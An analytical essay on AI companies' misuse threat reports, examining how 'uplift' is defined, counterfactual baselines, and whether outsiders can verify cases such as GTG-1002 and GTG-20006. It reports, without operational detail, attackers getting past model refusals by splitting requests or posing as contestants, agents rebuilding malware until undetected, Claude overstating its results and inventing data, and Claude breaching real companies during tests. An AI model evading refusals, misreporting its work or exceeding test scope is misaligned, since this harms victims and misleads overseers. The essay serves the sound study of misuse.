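# What company reports of AI misuse show about uplift

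## What the companies publish and what "uplift" means

Since 2024, the companies that build large AI models have published reports about people who misused those models for crime, espionage, propaganda or dangerous research. Most come from two American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Both employ investigators who look for abuse on the company's own services, close the accounts behind it and write up some of what they find. These publications are called threat reports, and the description of a single operation within one is a case study. The people running the operation are threat actors, a term the companies borrowed from computer security.

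Journalists and researchers often cite the case studies as proof that AI makes people who misuse it more dangerous. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains a typical example. A criminal used Claude Code, an agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks), to break into networks, steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations potentially affected within a month, including some in government, healthcare and the emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI "can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team".

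*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that cybercrime needs better risk models, and cites Anthropic's reporting as evidence that AI already gives attackers meaningful help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the more general claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The security news site CyberScoop wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. General news outlets carried the same message, as in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

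OpenAI has drawn more modest conclusions from its own cases. In October 2025, as CyberScoop reported, it found that the actors it had banned were mostly "building AI into their existing workflows". A year later, it said that two propaganda campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The two companies see different customers and in these passages are partly discussing different crimes, so both could be right. But readers cannot rely on either company's reports alone to learn how much AI adds.

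### Three kinds of disclosure

Some publications cover a single operation, such as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Periodic threat reports gather several case studies, often from unrelated fields, and introduce them with a summary of trends. Other publications give aggregate figures. For example, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity of 832 banned accounts by hacking technique and scores each account for risk.

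The work behind all three is much the same. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a process that starts with a lead from the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, an intelligence partner or public sources. Investigators then reconstruct what the actor was doing, name the people responsible where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. The last step is to share the findings "when relevant", so published case studies are an occasional by-product of work that mainly aims to stop abuse.

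The finished write-ups are fairly uniform. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a scam case has headings for the actor, their behaviour, the material the model produced and the impact. Anthropic tends to describe a hacking operation phase by phase, from the search for targets to the ransom note, and to state what the AI did in each. Some of its cases include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that others can use to recognise the same attack. These write-ups give a good deal of information about how the actor used the model, but OpenAI's outline has no heading for what the actor would have done without it.

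The reports began in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that they had closed accounts tied to state-backed hacking groups. OpenAI began reporting on covert influence operations later that year, and published further reports in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. During 2026 OpenAI also published shorter pieces on one or two operations at a time. These included *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, the Russian case in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October.

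Anthropic's report of 10 September 2026 is much larger, at 154 pages. It covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* called it the company's most detailed account of misuse so far.

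### Uplift is a difference between two outcomes

Uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what a person or group achieves. If A is what they achieved with the AI, and B is the counterfactual, what they would have achieved in the same case if the AI had not been available, then uplift is either the absolute difference, A − B, or the ratio, A / B.

In the extortion case, A can be counted as 17 organisations in a month. If the criminal would have got into 10 of them anyway, the gap is 7 and the ratio is 1.7. If the criminal would have got into only one, the gap is 16 and the ratio is 17. The case study would read much the same either way, because nearly everything in it describes A. Nobody could observe B, because the criminal lived through that month only once.

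A controlled uplift study approaches B by experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task, and take the difference between the groups' average results as the effect of the AI. They don't learn what any one participant would have done in the other group, but they can compare the averages because random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike.

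In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio to the gap because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. When B is zero the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a warning that the AI has made someone capable of a harmful act they couldn't carry out before. This warning is useful but crude, because the ratio is infinite whether a person's chance of success rises from zero to one in a thousand or from zero to near certainty.

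The two measures can also rank the same results in opposite orders. In the experiment behind *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners attempted computer-based biology tasks, some with AI models and some with ordinary internet access only. Overall accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a gap of some 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. (The headline figure, 4.16, comes with a confidence interval for an odds ratio, and a ratio of odds runs higher than a ratio of accuracies.) Two of the component tests came out like this:

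| Task | Without AI | With AI | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
| A DNA-fragment coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 0.61 | 4.7 |

AI helped more with virology when measured by the ratio, but the gap was more than twice as large for the coding. Estimating harm usually requires the gap, because damage depends on how many more attempts succeed, which can't be calculated from a ratio without its baseline.

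Uplift can also be zero or negative. On a third test in the same experiment, which used long-form virology questions, the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the label "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

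"Uplift" has other meanings too, which causes some confusion. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, while the British government's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another. That comparison doesn't involve people, and a new version can improve greatly on the last without changing what criminals achieve.

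### Without AI, but with what instead?

A full description of B includes what the actor would have used instead of AI. Three baselines are common, and they can lead to very different estimates of uplift for the same case.

One baseline for measuring uplift is a world without AI. Murray and colleagues start their risk models there, using threat intelligence, historical cases and expert review to estimate how often attacks occurred and succeeded when attackers made little or no use of AI. Attackers in that world still have everything they had before AI, including hired accomplices and software bought from other criminals.

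Most experiments use a narrower baseline, an individual with an internet connection. Vaccaro and colleagues insist that the comparison group have search engines and documentation, since comparing against a group with no resources would make the AI look better than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes basic internet access as the usual arrangement and points out a growing problem with it. Search engines now build AI into their results and AI-written text fills part of the web, so the comparison group also gets some help from AI. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home. Both raise B and make the measured uplift too small.

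The remaining baseline is another available model. If one company refuses a request or bans an account, the actor may turn to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring its use. OpenAI's February 2026 report gives an example. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

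Invented numbers for the extortion case show how much depends on the choice. Suppose again that the criminal reached 17 organisations with Claude.

| What the criminal would have used instead | Organisations reached | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine and free software only | 4 | 13 | 4.3 |
| No AI, but the whole criminal market | 8 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Another available AI model | 15 | 2 | 1.1 |

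The right row depends on the question. The no-AI row is for measuring how AI as a technology has affected crime, and the bottom row is for measuring what a single company changes by releasing a model or cutting someone off from it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes the company's perspective and computes uplift as the risk after an AI assistant is released with safeguards, minus the risk if its developer had not released it. This difference covers everyone who might attempt the harm, including people who would not have tried without the assistant.

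Company policies can be vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' own rules for dangerous capabilities, quotes one framework whose threshold is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The review criticizes the framework for never stating how much uplift is material. It is also unclear whether a rival's chatbot counts as a publicly available tool. If it does, each developer could find that its own model adds little to what the others offer, even though all the models together add a great deal.

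Anthropic's September 2026 report defines uplift as the boost that AI gives to an actor's capabilities, and also as the extra harm done with AI compared with the harm done without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The definition has the right form because it compares an outcome with a no-AI baseline, but it treats capability and harm as one quantity. An attacker's capability can grow without any increase in harm, for instance when a propagandist writes ten times as many posts and nobody reads them.

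Similarly, a break-in that takes three hours instead of three days does more damage only if the attacker uses the time saved on further victims or gets out before the defenders react. Murray and colleagues distinguish three factors more closely tied to harm: the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attacks, and the size and defences of the victims attackers can take on. Small gains of this kind can compound. If expected damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes, the success rate and the loss per success, raising all four by 20 percent roughly doubles it.

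### From a published case to a claim about danger

The step from "a criminal did this with Claude" to "AI makes criminals more dangerous" rests on four premises:

1. The reported facts are right.
2. AI made a difference, meaning that the actor would have achieved less without it.
3. The case is representative of the wider group that the conclusion is about.
4. The publisher's interests have not bent the account.

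The less ambitious conclusion that AI helped one particular extortionist requires only that the facts hold and that B was lower than A. A single well-supported case, even a very unusual one, shows that such a thing can happen, and for a catastrophic kind of misuse that may be all a policymaker needs to know. Claims about criminals in general, or about a trend, also require the case to be representative, and Anthropic's own statements differ on whether its cases are. In August 2025 it wrote that its cases probably reflected patterns across all the most advanced models. In its September 2026 report, it described its cases as the most notable and novel it had found and said they "aren't typical misuse".

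To judge how typical a case is, readers need a denominator, which is the total number of users, attempts or operations from which the reported cases come. Editors outside the companies maintain incident databases, public catalogues of reported harm linked to AI, drawn mostly from the news. These databases cover many developers, but they miss cases that journalists never heard about, and they also lack a denominator.

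The premise about the publisher's interests overlaps with the other three. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models, investigate the abuse themselves and decide what to publish. They could slant a report without saying anything false, through the facts they leave out, a generous guess at what the AI contributed, or their choice of cases. The slant could go in either direction, since a company may want the same report to make its model look powerful and its safeguards look effective.

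## Whether outsiders can check the reported facts

Much of the evidence for the events in case studies is in the AI company's own records, which outside readers cannot access. Other investigators can still test some claims, because the operations also left traces on other people's computers. The remaining claims depend entirely on the company's logs.

### What a provider sees of one operation

When an AI provider investigates an account, it can read the user's prompts, the model's answers and account data, such as how the owner signed up and paid. If the model was working as an agent, the provider can also read its tool calls (the instructions it sent to other software) and whatever the software sent back. For example, when an agent searches a victim's database, the results pass through the provider's systems because the model needs them to choose its next step. Investigators can therefore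 follow much of a break-in as it happens, whereas in a chatbot case they may see someone ask for code and never learn whether anybody ran it.

An AI provider sometimes knows about an intrusion that the victim missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into the live systems of three outside companies during tests of its hacking ability. Two of the companies hadn't known about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude hacked three real-life companies during security capabilities test*. A victim's silence is therefore weak evidence that a reported intrusion didn't happen.

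But a provider's logs cover only its own service, and an attacker can do part of the work by hand, with ordinary software or with a competitor's model. Account data can also point to the wrong person. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, one politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacks were mixed in with the customers' own traffic.

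The provider often can't see what happened afterwards either. It may read a ransom demand without learning whether anyone paid, or watch a user build malware without learning whether the user ever deployed it. Guru and colleagues gave banned accounts a risk score that adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score highly even when there is no known victim. They state that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

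The logs also contain attackers' boasts. Criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes. Another attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims through the rewards those companies offer for reporting security flaws. Anthropic rightly presents both as the actors' claims, but someone retelling the cases could easily state them as fact.

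### The dispute over GTG-1002

The best-known argument about checking a threat report concerns an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The operators directed Claude Code at about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign.

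Anthropic's investigators validated only "a handful of successful intrusions". They also found that Claude frequently overstated what it had achieved and occasionally invented data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully.

Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering these failures, but they also make its evidence harder to assess. Its investigators reconstructed the operation from records that included a model's unreliable claims of success. They also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, and the company did not explain how they checked that analysis.

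Many security specialists objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Toby Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without them, readers could not tell whether they had been victims of GTG-1002.

The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. The technology news site The Stack quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who listed other things such a report would usually contain, including the tools the attackers used and advice on who was at risk. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the affair as a marketing stunt and argued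 that attackers already wreck badly defended organisations with simple scripts.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This can protect the recipients, and some of them may have been able to confirm the intrusions. But the public still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what it shared and cannot know what the recipients found.

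Public indicators could have shown that particular servers attacked particular networks, but they would not have settled the argument about AI, because a connection from a server can look much the same whether a person or an agent made it. The security firm Volexity faced this difficulty in October 2025, when it concluded that a different hacking group, which it believed had links to China, was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It relied on a combination of signs, including the pace and variety of the campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It also published indicators that others could examine.

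Critics correctly said that the techniques were familiar, as Anthropic had already acknowledged. It wrote that the operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and that the attackers' own development work went into connecting them. It presented AI's role in directing the tools as the new element. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought it important that AI had largely directed the sequence. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, saw a hybrid of AI and human direction, and thought that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Outsiders would need the logs to tell how many of Claude's choices a fixed script could not have made.

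Some critics doubted that Claude could do the work. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why the models would do nearly everything attackers wanted when ordinary users got refusals, flattery and invented answers (remarks to Ars Technica, quoted in heise online). Claude's errors, which Anthropic itself reported, partly answer his question, since the attackers evidently had the same trouble. Toby Murray suggested that this unreliability might explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

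Later events have weakened the argument from capability much further. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world attack from end to end. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had carried out such an attack on its production systems. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, the agents were models under evaluation and took thousands of actions. This attack by newer models doesn't prove what an older one did for spies in September 2025, but critics can no longer reject Anthropic's account on the ground that AI agents can't do such things.

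Outsiders can't fully check the attribution to China either. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model over a private one, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed. Attribution may become harder as more attackers use AI. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on identifying attackers by their techniques, warns that groups using agents with the same abilities may start to leave similar traces.

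The case has since appeared in several reference works, which can make it look better supported than it is. The security organisation MITRE includes it in its widely used catalogue of attacks, but cites a single reference for every technique it lists. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 and wrote that it had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic's original report had mentioned government victims but not critical infrastructure. The score and the added claim came from the same company and gave outsiders nothing new to test.

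News coverage also introduced plain errors. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few successes. heise online made the opposite mistake, reporting that the attack had ultimately been prevented. Anyone can catch such errors by reading the original report.

### What "80 to 90 percent" counts

The best-known figure from GTG-1002, that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, is harder to check because Anthropic never defined it. In the full report, Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical" work and put human involvement at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", as though both were shares of the same thing. In the accompanying blog post, Anthropic left out the word "tactical" and said the AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restated the figure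 as a share of the effort involved in an intrusion.

Effort could mean actions, hours or difficulty, and the AI's share would differ greatly depending on which is meant. Counted by individual actions, its share would be above 95 percent, because the AI made thousands of requests and humans made a few dozen decisions.

Claude's share of the work can also be estimated from time. Anthropic's report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. These ranges put Claude's share of the time between 86 and 99 percent. The midpoints give about 95 percent, which is close to the published figure but somewhat higher.

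None of these calculations includes the time people spent preparing. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework around Claude was the hardest part of the whole system, and that humans did it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude worked for five hours on each of 30 targets and the operators spent 15 minutes on each. Claude would then have done 150 of 157.5 hours, or 95 percent. If the operators had also spent 1,000 hours building the framework, Claude's share would fall to 13 percent. Attackers can reuse a framework in many operations, so counting all the preparation time isn't right for every purpose either, but readers need to know whether Anthropic's figure includes it.

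Anthropic inferred the AI's share of the work from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. A rate of several requests per second rules out a person typing each one, but it doesn't show that the AI was making the decisions, because conventional software can also send requests that quickly. Anthropic's blog post originally described thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

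Retellings have also distorted the count of human decisions. Anthropic's blog post gave four to six per hacking campaign, but *BlueSTAR* leaves out "per hacking campaign", which makes it sound as if people intervened only four to six times in the whole operation. Anthropic's full report describes operators beginning a campaign by entering a target. If each of the 30 targets was a separate campaign, the total could have reached 120 to 180 decisions, though it was probably lower because many attempts must have failed early.

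Klein's account was more restrained than the headline number. He told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic" and that Claude moved from finding a target's systems to testing them only after a human had reviewed its results. The published evidence supports this description, since it shows an agent carrying out long stretches of work between human approvals, but it doesn't support a precise percentage. Even an exact share of the work would not measure uplift, because people or ordinary software might have done the same work without Claude.

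### GTG-20006: a case that other firms saw

Outsiders can check much more of a Russian espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic labelled the actor GTG-20006 and found its evidence consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. According to Anthropic, the actor copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

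Anthropic wrote that the actor used AI at every point in its operations. Agents monitored whether security products detected the actor's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human involved mostly adjusted these workflows. The actor also compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach guests' devices.

In its section for indicators of compromise, the case study directs readers to a Microsoft report on the hotel operation. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published on 31 July 2026, describes attacks on travellers through Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues in several countries since early May. Microsoft attributes them to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. The report lists four internet domains, six server addresses and two malware files, with the date on which each first appeared. A similar name also links the two accounts, as Anthropic lists malware called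 "CloudSyncSvc" and Microsoft describes a program that disguised itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

The security firm ReliaQuest published a third account, *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues), about a week before Microsoft's. The firm investigated the campaign from the victims' side and found compromised equipment in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft's list includes all four domains and all three server addresses that ReliaQuest published. Two firms with their own sources of data therefore saw the same infrastructure, and any organisation could search its records for those domains and addresses.

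The sources agree less about who was responsible. Capraro and colleagues thought the methods resembled those of APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence and separate from Midnight Blizzard, but they did not attribute the campaign to APT28 because they had found no shared servers or code. Microsoft acknowledged some resemblance to an earlier APT28 operation but attributed the campaign to Midnight Blizzard, citing several technical and operational overlaps.

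The evidence about AI is weaker still. Microsoft wrote that the attackers used AI "to support a significant portion of these operations". This general statement agrees with Anthropic's account, but the only specific evidence in Microsoft's report concerns one piece of malware, whose detailed comments and consistent style suggested to Microsoft that its author might have had AI help. Microsoft also observed that the attackers were revising another of their programs rapidly. This is consistent with Anthropic's account of agents rebuilding malware, but programmers could also have made the changes without AI.

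Microsoft's statement isn't fully independent either, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation and may have learned about the AI use from them. Capraro and colleagues, who mention no such collaboration, wrote nothing about the attackers using AI. They even thought one crude feature of the campaign might point to a less sophisticated or less careful actor than APT28. They may well have had no way to see the AI use, because a victim's network doesn't record how an attacker planned the operation or wrote the tools.

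Together, the three accounts establish that the hotel campaign was real and make a Russian state connection likely. They don't confirm that AI was involved at every stage, or that drone technology or identity records were stolen, since neither outside report describes those thefts. Retelling has exaggerated this case too. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* said the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's total included some that appeared only in the actor's planning or reconnaissance.

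### Which claims outsiders can test

The table ranks the main kinds of claim from the easiest for outsiders to test to the hardest.

| Claim | Who could test it | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers used particular servers or malware | Anyone with network records, if the indicators are public | No public indicators | Microsoft and Capraro and colleagues list many of the same servers |
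| They broke into an organisation or stole its data | The victim, and others if the victim speaks publicly | A handful of unnamed victims | Outside support for the hotel attacks, but not for the drone or identity-record thefts |
| A particular state was responsible | Governments and security firms that track the same groups | Anthropic's judgement, with some evidence withheld | Microsoft agrees; Capraro and colleagues saw a resemblance to another Russian group |
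| AI played some part | Investigators who recover code or notice telling errors, though rarely with certainty | Anthropic's logs | Microsoft agrees, after working with Anthropic |
| AI did most of the work | Only someone with the provider's logs | 80 to 90 percent, with no stated unit | AI "at every point", with no percentage |
| The work would otherwise have needed a larger team | Nobody can observe this directly | Klein's estimate of about ten people | A general statement that such campaigns recently needed many skilled operators |

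A claim that outsiders can't easily check may still be true. The provider's logs are better evidence of how much work the AI did than anything an outside firm could collect, but only the provider can read them. Anthropic could make its claims easier to check without publishing sensitive material by defining what its percentage measures and letting an independent investigator examine a sample of the logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, asked for something similar after the GTG-1002 report. CyberScoop reported that she wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often humans had intervened. She also wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools, but nobody could determine that from the logs alone.

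## What would have happened without AI

Even complete logs would show only what an actor did with AI. Accounts of misuse often run together four claims about what the AI contributed:

1. The actor used AI.
2. AI did most of the work.
3. AI saved the actor effort.
4. AI let the actor do something otherwise out of reach.

Only saved effort and extended reach count as uplift.

The Russian group APT28 used AI with little obvious uplift when it deployed new malware against Ukraine in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that the malware used a language model to write commands for collecting system information and copying documents, then ran them. Programmers usually write such commands into the malware themselves. Getting them from a model may make the malware harder for security software to recognise, but the attackers didn't need a model to steal the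 documents.

AI can do 90 percent of a job and still provide no uplift. Suppose a break-in takes a skilled person 100 hours by hand, and an agent takes over 90 of them. If the person would otherwise have done that work by hand, each break-in now takes them 10 hours, and they can attempt ten times as many. But the agent adds nothing if a free script would have done the same work, and the provider's log would look similar in both cases.

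A small contribution from AI can also matter a great deal, because one correct answer could determine whether an intruder who is stuck gets any further. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a hacking group with suspected links to China that asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with types of systems the group didn't know well, including cloud infrastructure.

### A lone hacktivist with 14 victims

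In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses the name GTG-50029 for the hacktivist (politically motivated hacker) who ran a campaign on stolen access keys. The hacker, a French speaker working alone, attacked European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker had got inside at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and these included people's political opinions.

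The published facts are consistent with both a small and a large effect from AI. If the same person would have breached 12 of the targets unaided, AI added two victims and the ratio is about 1.2. But one person working by hand might have had time to attack only six. At the same success rate, they would have breached two, so AI added 12 victims and the ratio is 7.

Some details suggest that the actor was already capable. The actor wrote a custom scanner that searched publicly shared software packages for exposed keys, tested the keys it found and switched between them. A campaign that runs on stolen keys can't start until the attacker has found one, so the actor probably had some of this skill before Claude helped, although they could have used another model or a paid account to start.

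Other details suggest a larger effect. The actor broke into at least four sites through a publicly undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. Claude helped to develop and debug the attack in a single session. If those four sites are among the 14 victims, and the actor would not have got into any of them without Claude, the total without Claude is at most 10 and the ratio is at least 1.4. This estimate is better grounded than a guess about the whole campaign because it concerns one identifiable step, but it still assumes that the actor couldn't have found the flaw or another way in without Claude.

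Counting break-ins also leaves out the search engine the actor built, which may have been the most harmful part of the campaign. The actor loaded it with tens of millions of rows of personal data and published it on the dark web, where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name. Much of the data came from earlier leaks, so this harm didn't depend entirely on the 14 breaches. The uplift here was in software engineering, and a good programmer could have built something similar with more time. Uplift can therefore differ within the same case between break-ins and exposing people's private data.

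Anthropic presented the case as evidence that AI is turning low-level hacktivists into "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-resourced groups that pursue their targets over long periods. Supporting that claim requires some record of what this person could do before using AI, but the case study describes only the campaign with AI.

### Did such campaigns need a team?

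Anthropic also wrote that the hacktivist, a criminal crew and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that "even just a year ago" would have required many skilled operators. The criminal crew, GTG-50014, is the best test of this claim because its campaign can be compared with its past activity. Anthropic suspects that the crew's members are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays.

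Anthropic acknowledged that many criminals searched the internet for ways into networks, stole data for sale and extortion, and resold their access, and that "this was the case before AI". A realistic estimate of what these criminals would have achieved without AI is therefore well above zero, which counts partly against the claim of uplift. Anthropic also found several clusters of operators, each apparently with its own tools and working methods, so the relevant comparison is between a collective with AI and one without it, not between one person with AI and a team.

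Some of the automation was also ordinary. One operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them with TruffleHog, an existing tool that finds passwords and keys left in code. This pipeline and a second one, which gathered stolen GitHub tokens, supplied the initial access for most of that operator's confirmed breaches. AI may have helped write the pipelines, but such searches can run without it.

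The case that AI helped is stronger for what the criminals did once they were inside a network. Companies arrange their systems differently, so a script written for one victim often fails on the next. An agent can examine an unfamiliar network, write a suitable script, see what went wrong and try again. According to Anthropic, the operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let their holder log in as someone else, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work. In another case, the attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

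These speeds would be strong evidence if Anthropic had also reported how many hours a theft used to take the collective, how many victims it had each month and how many people it needed. Without those figures, the case suggests only that AI saved a lot of labour, especially in exploring victims' networks. The same people might still have robbed many of the same companies without AI, but more slowly.

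### Partial substitutes for the missing comparison

One way to estimate what an actor would have done without AI is to compare its activity before and after it adopted AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group, had moved from publicly available hacking tools to custom malware while using Gemini for research, and called this an evolution in the group's capability. Comparing the group with its earlier self rules out differences between groups, but the group may have changed for reasons other than AI. It may have hired better programmers, or it may have already decided to write its own tools and consulted Gemini as a result.

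Using AI also hurt TEMP.Zagros. When its hackers asked Gemini for help with a script, they revealed the address of their control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. A fair estimate of uplift would subtract such losses.

Anthropic's report describes another case with a similar before and after. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms, turned to the AI industry and attacked about thirty companies in roughly four days. That pace may overstate the acceleration, because the actor had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. Working out how much of the pace came from AI would require knowing how fast the same person could repeat a successful method before.

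Similar groups that don't use AI would make a useful comparison, but they may no longer exist. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, assumed that all threat actors use AI and said it had helped their operations. If he is right, researchers can only make comparisons with earlier years, when defences and targets were different, or with groups that adopted AI late. Late adopters probably already differed from early ones in skill and caution. Researchers could allow for this by comparing how much each group's activity changed when it adopted AI, but they would need to know the adoption dates, and each provider can see only when a group started using its own models.

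Investigators can also estimate how much human labour an operation would have needed. Anthropic's Jacob Klein put the figure for GTG-1002 at about ten people. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) made a similar judgement about the hacking group APT45, which had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google concluded that the resulting arsenal "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance".

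Investigators' estimates of how much labour an AI replaced deserve some weight, because investigators know roughly how long attacks take. But the estimates cover the labour needed to reproduce everything the AI did, which an attacker without AI would be foolish to attempt. Agents cost little enough to run that they can pursue many poor leads, while a person would pick the most promising ones. Even if it would take ten people to match an AI's output, one person might do more than a tenth of the harm. It would be more useful to ask several experts separately what the particular actor would have done without AI, so that readers can see how far the experts disagree.

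Refused requests are the nearest thing to an experiment in the companies' records, because the model withholds its help from one step and investigators can watch what the actor does next. Three examples come from three companies:

- A Russian-speaking malware developer met refusals when asking ChatGPT directly for malicious code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead, and probably assembled them elsewhere.
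- A group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had broken into. After a refusal, as Google Threat Intelligence Group reported, the group pretended to be taking part in a hacking contest and received useful advice.
- A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to claims from anonymous sources, according to Anthropic.

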